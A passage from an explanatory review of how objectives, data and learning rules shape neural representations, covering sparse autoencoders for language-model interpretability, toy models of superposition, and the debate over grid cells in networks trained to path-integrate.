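That is an improvement, although they already knew what the model had to reproduce. Brito and Gerstner also found that a penalty on the number of active units gives shorter filters, but the number of neurons and how the images were prepared affected the shapes more. They warn that it isn't easy to distinguish between models by the variety of shapes either. The learning rule is also a problem, because in both Rehn and Sommer's network and the original one, each synapse needs information about the receptive fields of many other neurons,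 often distant ones, and it is unclear how real synapses would get it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers now use almost the same objective to study language models. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the model stores more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to describe the activity more clearly. It converts the activity in one layer into a much larger set of units, called latents, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs the original activity from them. Its training minimises

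reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the latents

or, in the popular TopK version, minimises only the reconstruction error but keeps the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, had already studied codes with more patterns than the input has dimensions.

The mathematics is similar, but sparsity does a different job. In the account of V1, sparsity is part of the explanation, because the cells are supposed to detect edges as a result of some pressure towards sparse activity. A language model learns to predict text, and the researcher adds the sparsity afterwards because a sparse description is easier to read. Finding sparse features in this way doesn't show that the model's own training favoured them. The autoencoder has a training recipe too:

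features = Train(autoencoder's architecture, its objective, its learning rule, activity of the language model, seed)

The language model is only one of the five arguments. Researchers can vary the arguments one at a time to find out how much the features depend on the model.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) and on versions of the same models with random weights. They then used a common automatic test of whether latents are interpretable. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation, and the score measures how well that explanation predicts which words activate the latent. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random models, especially among the larger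 ones. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random code, the scores fell to about chance.

The features did differ. Latents from the random models tended to respond to one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, later layers had latents that responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against the automatic score than against sparse autoencoders. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

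In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. Each autoencoder had about 33,000 latents. They paired the latents to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its input and output weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle). Only 42% were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds for the small model, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the others.

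Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well, but the closest latent in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated to it. Autoencoders with a penalty on total activity agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Longer training increased the agreement, and a larger number of latents reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but that researchers should not treat them as a complete list of what the model uses.

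These percentages weight every latent equally, so they overstate the disagreement for most purposes. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an autoencoder trained with a new seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and to preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect on their own and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

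They also found that the unstable features often belonged to a small subspace that did reappear across seeds, though each seed divided it up differently. The points spread around a circle are a simple case. The plane containing the circle is a real property of the data, but no pair of axes in that plane is sparser than another, so something else must determine which pair training finds.

Intervening on a language model can show that a feature matters without showing that the model has exactly that feature. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues swapped Texas and California features taken from a replacement model they had trained to be sparse. Their experiment is good evidence that the language model uses something about the state to find the capital. But a replacement model trained from another random seed might have divided the same information among different features, and a similar intervention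 on those could have worked equally well.

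## A toy model that predicts when networks store more features than they have dimensions

Superposition is when a layer stores more features than it has neurons. Many researchers suspect that language models do this. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 dimensions, so at most 1,000 features can each have a direction at right angles to all the others. If the layer stores 5,000 features, some of their directions must overlap, and reading a feature whose direction overlaps with others also picks up a little of those others. This unwanted signal is called interference.

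The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds to this definition the condition that a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to within a stated error. Without this condition, a layer that jumbled 5,000 features beyond recovery would count as storing them.

Superposition also differs from polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons represent "dog" as (1, 1) and "aeroplane" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, but the two directions are at right angles, so there is no interference and no superposition.

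In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) asked when training should produce superposition. They built networks small enough to work out part of the answer on paper, then checked it by training the networks.

### The model

The network receives a list of feature values x, squeezes it into a narrower layer h, and tries to reconstruct the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

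Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and the network uses the same directions to read the features back. The bias b adds a constant to each output, and the rectifier, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature is active with probability p, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise its value is zero. Training minimises

loss = sum over inputs and features of importance × (true value − reconstructed value)²

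where the importance of a feature stands for how much a real network would gain from knowing it. Unlike Olshausen and Field's objective, this one has no penalty on activity, so any sparsity is in the data.

For a version of the network without the rectifier, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that training in effect minimises

sum over features i of Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + sum over pairs i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

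where I is importance. The first sum falls when more features have a direction of full length. The second rises when directions overlap. Without the rectifier, it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions, and the network keeps the most important ones.

The rectifier makes some of the interference harmless. If one feature is active and another has an overlapping direction, the second feature's output should be zero. A negative overlap pushes that output below zero, and the rectifier sets it back to zero. A negative bias can cancel the effect of a small positive overlap. Interference is most harmful when several features are active at once, so it matters how often each feature is active. If two features are independently active with probability p = 0.1, exactly one is active 18% of the time and both are active only 1% of the time.

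### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension to store them in. One solution gives them opposite directions, with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias. The stored value is then h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

- If the features are 0.8 and 0, then h = 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is exactly right.
- If the features are 0.8 and 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values.

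The loss is therefore zero unless both features are active, in which case it is twice the square of the smaller value. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the square of the smaller one averages 1/6, so the loss averages 1/3 when both features are active. This happens with probability p², so the expected loss is p²/3.

The other solution stores only the first feature and always predicts the mean of the second, p/2. Its loss is the variance of the second feature. That feature's average square is p/3, so the variance is p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4.

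| Probability that a feature is active | Cost of sharing | Cost of keeping one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |

Sharing gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the loss is 1.1 × p²/6 with sharing and a tenth of the second feature's variance if that feature is dropped, so sharing gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16.

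The figure of 4/7 compares only these two solutions, but training can also adjust the biases and the lengths of the weights. If it shortens the opposite weights to about 0.71 and −0.71 and sets both biases to p/2, both outputs are wrong by (x₁ + x₂ − p)/2 before the rectifier. The expected loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature. The rectifier can only reduce this loss, because it replaces negative outputs with zero and the true values are never negative. When the features are equally important, some form of sharing therefore beats keeping one feature whenever p is below 1, although the advantage becomes small as p approaches 1.

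Reading both features back requires the rectifier. With p = 0.1, the shared solution with full-length weights loses about 5% of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues note that any purely linear decoder would lose at least half when two features are stored in one dimension.

### Phase changes and polygons

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying how often the features were active and how much the second one mattered, from a tenth as much as the first to ten times as much. They trained ten networks for each combination, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The networks stored only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions along their single dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp. In their calculations, the loss curves of two arrangements cross, so the best arrangement changes suddenly even when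 frequency or importance changes gradually. They compare this to a phase change in physics, such as ice melting.

With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, they found three arrangements:

- When the features were always active, the two most important ones had directions at right angles, and the network dropped the other three.
- When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the four most important ones formed two opposite pairs, and the network dropped the fifth.
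- When each feature was zero 90% of the time, all five were stored, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

In a regular pentagon with directions of length 1, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. The rectifier removes the negative interference. Training sets a slightly negative bias to reduce the positive interference and makes the directions a little longer to compensate for the bias.

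A larger experiment had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

share of a dimension = |Wᵢ|² ÷ sum over all features j of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. For the pentagon this is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or about 0.4. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also assigns each feature a number from 0 to 1, which it calls the feature's capacity. One might expect the shares to fall smoothly as features become rarer, but they clustered at particular fractions, each corresponding to a shape:

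| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues thought the pattern seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly specific to their model. They said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

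Even in the toy model, training did not always find the best arrangement. In experiments with five features in two dimensions, when one feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, two opposite pairs had a lower loss than a pentagon. But gradient descent did not easily move from one shape to the other, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. We can therefore predict the best arrangement from the objective, the data and the width, but not which arrangement a particular run will reach.

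### Months in a circle

Most of these experiments used features that occur independently, but features in real text are often correlated, as "December" and "Christmas" are. Elhage and colleagues also tried some artificial correlations. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was less, and merged into one if there was very little. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

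Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a chunk of Wikipedia, and the network had to compress this record into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as researchers had already found in language models. Nearby months occur together more often than distant ones, and principal component analysis of those correlations also gives a circle.

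Overlap between related words can help the network. For example, "December" adds to the output for "Christmas", which is usually right when both words are present. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" from that word alone, but in 81% of real passages containing it, the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar passages did not contain "Beatles", the negative bias and the rectifier suppressed the false signal.

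Whether the circle appears also depends on the layer's width. Prieto and colleagues made artificial data with twelve features whose correlations formed a ring. The network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. In the text experiment, words with related meanings clustered together in a layer of 200 dimensions, but much less in one of 800.

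The clusters reappeared at 800 dimensions when the researchers added weight decay, a common part of the learning rule that pulls every weight towards zero. Storing d features with full-length directions requires weights whose squares add up to about d. A solution that relies on correlations needs a total of only about m, the number of dimensions, so weight decay favours it. Predicting the arrangement therefore requires knowing the architecture and the learning rule as well as the data and the objective.

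Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle mathematically. They started with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a simple model learns for each word from how often words appear near each other. Such a model in effect scores each pair of words by

score = (P − Q) ÷ ½(P + Q)

where P is how often the two words occur together and Q is how often they would do so by chance. Training finds directions whose overlaps match the scores as well as possible. Here is an example with invented frequencies. Suppose the name of each season occurs near itself three times as often as chance would predict, near the neighbouring seasons exactly as often as chance, and near the opposite season a third as often. The scores are 1, 0 and −1. Four directions at quarter turns round a circle reproduce all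 of them:

- winter (1, 0)
- spring (0, 1)
- summer (−1, 0)
- autumn (0, −1)

The circle comes from a symmetry in the score, which depends only on how far apart two seasons are. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which predicts that months form a closed loop and historical years form an open curve with ripples whose size and frequency can be calculated. Their predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activity of large language models.

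They also changed the data to test where the circle comes from. They deleted the months' co-occurrences with one another from Wikipedia's statistics and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which is ambiguous), because their co-occurrences with other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to recover it. The circle could therefore survive the deletion of every sentence that mentions two months and still come from word statistics.

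This is a strong genetic explanation, because it predicts the form of a representation from the data before anyone examines the network. But the proof covers only word embeddings, which give each word one fixed direction, while language models also use context. Karkada and colleagues describe a case where a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, and the circle became rounder from layer to layer. Their theory does not explain this change.

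A circle or a map inside a network can also arise without correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say where one American city lies relative to another, such as north-west of it. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned something close to a map of the United States, presumably because coordinates make the task easy. When the researchers removed the directions that carried the coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 22%. Finding a map in a network is therefore not enough to tell whether it came from correlations in the data or from the task.

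### Superposition and the size of language models

A language model's loss, which measures its prediction error, falls in a regular way as the model gets larger. This pattern is known as a scaling law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a version of the toy model to explain part of it.

Weight decay controlled the amount of superposition. With strong decay, the network represented only the most frequent features, and the loss came mainly from the features it dropped. How quickly the loss fell with width depended on how common those features were. With weight decay reversed, so that short feature vectors grew, the network represented nearly all the features, and the loss came from interference between them. When many directions share m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width should halve the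 loss. In the toy model it roughly did, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. Treating each token as a feature, they found that the squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted a curve of the form 1/m^α to the part of the loss that depends on model size and found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. At α = 0.91, doubling the width leaves 53% of that part of the loss, compared with the predicted 50%.

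The agreement is encouraging, but the exponent alone is weak evidence for superposition. Liu and colleagues mention another theory that predicts the same 1/m law, in which many parts of a wide network do the same job and their errors average out. The measured overlaps are more specific evidence, but the toy model leaves out the layers that process text, which also contribute to the loss and tend to be more numerous in wider models. Language models are not trained with reversed weight decay, so Liu and colleagues did not establish why these models have strong superposition.

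The toy model is also mainly about storage. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values in superposition, but Shi and colleagues report that, for some families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute the answers than to store them. A layer might therefore be wide enough to store its features but not wide enough for all the computations that use them.

### Neurons shared by accident

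Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and aeroplanes, even when the network has more than enough neurons for every feature. Finding such a neuron therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network ran out of room.

The random starting weights connect each feature most strongly to one neuron. Training then tends to strengthen that connection, especially under pressure towards sparse activity. Lecomte and colleagues find that if two features start out most strongly connected to the same neuron, training can strengthen the overlap instead of removing it. They identify regularisation (an added pressure on the weights or activity, such as a sparsity penalty) and noise in the neurons as possible causes.

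The chance that two features start on the same neuron is 1 divided by the number of neurons. With 256 features there are 32,640 pairs, so a layer of 256 neurons would have about 128 such collisions on average, and a layer of 4,096 neurons would still have about eight. Some of these collisions disappear during training. But if the two features have weights of opposite sign, the rectifier can separate them as it did in the two-feature case, and sharing a neuron doesn't increase the loss as long as they are never active together. Gradient descent then doesn't undo the sharing. If the features were sometimes active together, sharing would increase the loss, and training might move them to different neurons.

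Features can therefore share a neuron because the objective rewards sharing or only because it doesn't prevent it. Retraining with wider layers or new seeds could help distinguish the two cases. In the toy model, superposition caused by too few dimensions disappears once the layer has a dimension for every feature, whereas accidental sharing only becomes less common as the layer gets wider. A new seed should also change which features share a neuron by accident. Elhage and colleagues expect correlations in the data to influence which features share when there are too few dimensions, so the same pairings in repeated runs would suggest a cause in the data.

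In language models, researchers first have to check that a neuron really responds to unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron can seem to respond to several concepts because they share a word. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may only detect the word "bank", and a measure that counted it as storing two features would overestimate superposition.

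## The dispute over grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Elhage and colleagues wrote out their toy model's whole objective, so readers can see which terms produce the polygons. Researchers who train networks to navigate have often summed up their objective as "path integration". Since 2022, two groups have argued about whether that objective explains the grid cells in the brain or other choices by the researchers produced the grid cells in the networks.

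### Grid cells and path integration

Path integration means working out where you are from your own movements. A rat that runs 3 metres east and then 4 metres north from its nest in the dark can head straight back, a distance of 5 metres, only if it has kept track of both movements.

Two kinds of cell in a rat's brain respond to its position. A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the rat is at one or a few seemingly random places. A grid cell, in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex, fires at many places, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each of these places has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The spacing increases by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

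Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why modules suit path integration. A corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, would need 12 place cells if each fired at only one position. Two modules can identify every position with seven cells: three that each fire at every third position, and four that each fire at every fourth. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second are active (counting from 0), a combination that no other position has. After a step to the right, each module activates its next cell, returning to cell 0 after its last, so cells 2 and 0 become active. The same rule works everywhere in the corridor. Cells that fired at random sets of positions could also identify each position, but the brain would have to learn a separate update for every combination.

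The evidence that brains use grid cells in this way is good but not conclusive. Mice with disrupted grid cells do worse at tasks that depend on path integration. However, peer reviewers for *eLife* thought Dorrell and Whittington's review overstated this evidence, partly because path integration is hard to isolate in rodent experiments, and the two agreed to soften their wording.

### The networks of 2018

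In 2018 Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, to track position from velocity:

new activity = f(W × old activity + V × velocity + b)

Training adjusts W, V and b, and f is each unit's response curve. The networks had to output their x and y coordinates. Some units came to fire in grid patterns, though the grids were often square, and others fired in parallel bands.

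In the same year, Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to predict the activity of simulated place cells. They found somewhat grid-like units in a layer with heavy dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

These networks were not trained to produce grids, so the grids seemed to come from the task, which suggested that the brain has grid cells because it path-integrates. That would have been a success for explaining brains by objective, learning rule and architecture. But the two results did not agree on the shape of the grid, and critics later argued that Banino's hexagonal units looked no more regular than smoothed random noise.

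### How the target can select hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, offered a mathematical account of when grids appear and which shape they take. It starts from the target. Let P list the activity of every simulated place cell at every location, and let G list the activity of the network's hidden units at the same locations. A linear readout W has to recover P from G, so training reduces

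error = ‖P − GW‖²

The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the readout always adjusts quickly to the best W for the current G, and the hidden units' patterns stay at right angles to one another with a fixed length. Reducing the error then means finding the patterns that capture most of the variation in the targets. A single unit's pattern g changes at the rate Σg − λg, where Σ = PPᵀ (up to scale) measures how similar the targets are at each pair of locations, and λ enforces the fixed length.
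2. Suppose the place cells cover the floor evenly, so that the similarity of two locations depends only on how far apart they are and in which direction. The solutions are then waves, which look like stripes across the floor. Each wave grows at a rate set by its power in the targets, meaning how much of that spatial frequency a place cell's firing pattern contains.
3. The shape of the place cells therefore determines which stripes win. A plain bell-shaped bump (a Gaussian) contains mostly low frequencies. If one subtracts a wider bump, leaving a ring of inhibition around the centre, an intermediate frequency can win.
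4. Stripes of the winning width can run in any direction, and all directions grow equally fast. A ban on negative activity breaks the tie in favour of three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

The choice of bump matters a great deal in step 3. This table gives the power at several frequencies for a plain bump and for two ways of subtracting a bump twice as wide:

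| Frequency (radians per bump width) | Plain bump | Difference, equal totals | Difference, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform activity) | 1.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With a single bump, uniform activity grows fastest and no grid forms. When one bump is subtracted from another with the same total, the two cancel at frequency zero, and stripes spaced about 6.5 times the narrow bump's width grow fastest. If the bumps instead have the same height, the wider one has four times the total of the narrow one, so they don't cancel at frequency zero and uniform activity again grows fastest.

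The ban on negative activity could favour hexagons because replacing negative values with zero distorts a hexagonal pattern less than a square one. Three waves of height 1, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. Two such waves at right angles make a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Without the ban, the theory allows square lattices. This fits Cueva and Wei's results, because their units could have negative activity.

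This derivation doesn't use velocity. Sorscher and colleagues even found grid-like units in a simple network that only had to reproduce such targets, with no movement to track. Yet the first highlight of a later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, was that "RNNs [recurrent networks] trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". This highlight mentions the task and the ban on negative activity but not the target.

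### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how likely a network trained to path-integrate is to develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated box 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the units' response curve, the optimiser, the target, the loss, the random seed and several other settings.

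Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as successful if its average error was below 10 cm. Their test for grids was lenient, because a network passed if just one hidden unit scored high enough for hexagonal symmetry, and patterns that do not repeat can also score high. Most networks learned the task, but fewer than 10% of those had any units that might be grid-like. The search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so a broader one would probably have found a smaller share.

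Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the target the networks were trained to output. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain bumps did not develop them. Grid cells appeared when the target was a "difference of softmaxes", which is one bump minus a wider one, with both normalized to the same total. The earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used the softmax version. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version described in the papers, they got no grid cells, as the last column of the table would suggest.

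According to the theory, other differences of Gaussians should have worked, but they rarely did. In a dense search of 1,086 runs within the range the theory allows, one run scored better than the softmax networks. Two runs with the same settings but different seeds scored poorly.

Even the successful networks lacked important properties of real grid cells. Almost all had a single module, and its spacing grew with the width of the target bumps. The programmer chose that width, so the spacing couldn't count as a prediction about rats. Grids also appeared only when the width was right. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, 12 cm worked well, while 11 cm and 13 cm did not.

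They then made the simulated place cells more realistic. Real place cells vary in width, and many fire in several places. When the targets varied in the same way, the networks tracked position just as accurately, but the grid cells disappeared. Step 2 of the theory explains why this could happen, since it requires the similarity between targets to follow the same pattern across the floor.

A 2021 result seemed to favour the networks. Nayebi and colleagues reported that such networks predicted recordings from a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that the networks did well because their activity varied in many independent ways, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. They found that networks with more varied activity scored higher, but called this evidence preliminary. Two other groups found the same relationship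 in models of vision and hearing. This relationship is another reason to doubt that a network with a high score must have been trained on the brain's objective.

### The reply and the rejoinder

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that the new simulations were entirely consistent with their theory. They wrote that hexagonal grid cells appear robustly when the theory predicts them and not otherwise.

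This defence of the theory is reasonable, at least in outline, because networks that have other targets and no grids do not refute a theory about which targets produce grids. But accepting the defence means accepting that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids, which was the main point of the criticism.

In their rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) objected to researchers choosing an unlikely target because it produces grids, then presenting the grids as a natural result of path integration. They said they did not object to tuning itself. They also disputed several of the theory's predictions with new experiments.

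| Question | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can plain bumps as targets produce lattices? | Yes, with suitable settings | Only with further ingredients, such as heavy dropout |
| Do grids depend on the exact width of the targets? | No; they appear from 11 to 13 cm | Yes, in a search from 8 to 20 cm |
| Does a ban on negative activity favour hexagons over squares? | Yes | No; networks learn both |
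| Does the theory explain trained path integrators? | Yes; it predicts when grids appear | Only partly; its conditions are not sufficient |

Plain bumps resemble real place cells more closely than bumps with a ring of inhibition do, so the disagreement about them matters. Sorscher's group released code that produces square lattices from plain bumps. The code uses a more complicated architecture, similar to Banino's, in which dropout switches off half the units in one layer. Schaeffer's group rewrote the code in a newer programming framework, according to FieteLab's *Sorscher 2022 Reproduction*, and varied its settings. With less dropout, or none, the lattices vanished but the networks navigated just as well. In the simpler architecture, the group tried plain bumps from 5 to 50 cm wide and found no lattices more regular than smoothed noise.

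The two sides make contradictory claims about the same settings for the width of the targets. One difference between their experiments was that Sorscher's networks had 4,096 hidden units and Schaeffer's had 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore repeated their search with 4,096 units and still found that small changes in target width could remove the grids.

They also tested step 4 by replacing units that can have negative activity with units that cannot. Scores for hexagonal symmetry rose, as the theory predicts, but scores for square symmetry rose more. They had trained for 20 times as long as Sorscher's group, so too little training can't explain the square patterns. The cause may be that the derivation's assumptions don't hold. For example, gradient descent in a recurrent network isn't guaranteed to keep the units' patterns at right angles.

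### Grid cells without place-cell targets

Schaeffer and colleagues later proposed their own objective in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023). They trained a network without giving it a target representation for any position. Each velocity selects its own set of recurrent weights, so the network still has to update its activity from movement. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, training pushes the activity for different positions apart, keeps small distances in the activity proportional to distances on the floor, and limits the network's capacity. Activity can't be negative, and its overall size stays fixed. The network developed several modules of aligned grid cells.

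The way the objective pushes positions apart seems to be what produces several modules. It uses a penalty of roughly this form:

penalty = exp(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the activities for two positions. With σ = 1, increasing d from 0.5 to 1.5 cuts the penalty from 0.88 to 0.32. Increasing it from 3 to 4 saves only about 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on positions that the network still confuses. Many other objectives are linear in similarity, so they keep rewarding the network for separating positions that it can already tell apart.

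Dorrell and Whittington compared the two kinds of objective directly, with and without a requirement that the code permit path integration. With few neurons, the best codes were:

| Objective | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered firing spots | Several modules of grid cells |

With more neurons than positions, all four objectives gave place cells.

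Some researchers conclude that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that permits path integration, but that more efficient codes exist without this requirement. Grid cells waste capacity because every cell in a module responds identically at two positions exactly one lattice spacing apart. Rotating the cells' lattices relative to one another would remove this ambiguity but would also destroy the simple rule for updating the code as position changes.

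Path integration has a more specific role in Sorscher's networks than the 2018 papers gave it. It aligns the hexagonal lattices, whose shape comes from the training targets. Targets with a ring of inhibition can produce hexagons without any movement, but the lattices then fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has seen in rats. Training on the same targets with path integration aligns the two groups. One of the *eLife* reviewers also pointed out that the small variations in orientation and spacing within Sorscher's modules loosely match those in real modules.

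Even a network with convincing grid cells may not use them to navigate. Dorrell and Whittington report that, in standard recurrent networks, researchers traced path integration to units that fire in bands, and that the networks could still path-integrate without their grid cells. Each set of band units tracks movement along one direction, and the grid units seem to combine the band units' outputs to satisfy the rest of the objective. In the leading explanation of path integration in the brain, cells that respond to both position and heading push activity from one grid cell to the next. No network trained on these tasks has reproduced that mechanism. Researchers could find this difference only by examining how the trained networks work.

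### Sweeps as a test of an explanation

Saying that a network is trained to path-integrate doesn't fully specify its objective. A programmer also has to decide how the network reports its position, which could be as coordinates, plain bumps of activity or bumps surrounded by a ring of inhibition. If path integration explains the grids, they should survive changes to anything that explanation doesn't mention, including the output format.

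A hyperparameter sweep like Schaeffer's varies the settings that the programmer chooses before training, to test whether a property depends on them. If the property disappears under some setting, the explanation should include that setting. The sweep extends counterfactual retraining by making many changes instead of one, and by varying the training recipe instead of the random seed. Brito and Gerstner ran a similar test on edge detectors and found that they were more robust, appearing under many different learning functions.

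The overall percentage of networks in a sweep that develop grids can mislead, because it depends on which networks the researchers chose to train. Suppose 900 of 1,000 networks with one target develop grids and none of 10,000 with other targets do. The overall share is 8%, but it would be 47% if the researchers had trained only 900 networks with other targets. The share among networks with the right target is 90% in both cases, so that is the figure to report.

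An explanation that works only in a narrow range of settings can still be true, but someone has to check that the brain meets its conditions. Dorrell and Whittington don't find the narrow range damaging, since the brain could have the right settings. They seem right to be more worried that the theory needs place cells with a ring of inhibition, because real place cells fit a plain bump better.

Adjusting the settings until grids appear, and then taking the grids as evidence for the task, makes it harder to draw conclusions. One of the *eLife* reviewers made this criticism of Sorscher's approach. Dorrell and Whittington replied that fitting a theory always involves both its purpose and its parameters, and that the remedy is to run sweeps and limit the claims accordingly. But it still matters for prediction that biologists had known about grid cells since 2005. Schaeffer and colleagues think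 it highly improbable that these networks would have led anyone to predict them.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect training objectives to predict some properties of a network more reliably than others. Any network that tracks position must represent it somehow, so a researcher can predict that the network's activity as a whole will contain that information. But a network can spread the same information over thousands of units in many ways, and the task alone does not determine whether any single unit fires in a hexagonal grid.

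## What the learning rule adds: deep linear networks

Sorscher's theory of grid cells relied on assumptions that gradient descent may not satisfy, and nobody could calculate what would happen if it didn't. Researchers can calculate the whole course of training for deep linear networks, which are simpler.

A deep linear network leaves out the curve that each unit normally applies to its sum. With two layers of weights, its output is

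output = W₂ × W₁ × input

Multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives a single table of weights, so a one-layer network could compute the same functions. The extra layer only changes how the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for that learning process in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

### How a linear network learns

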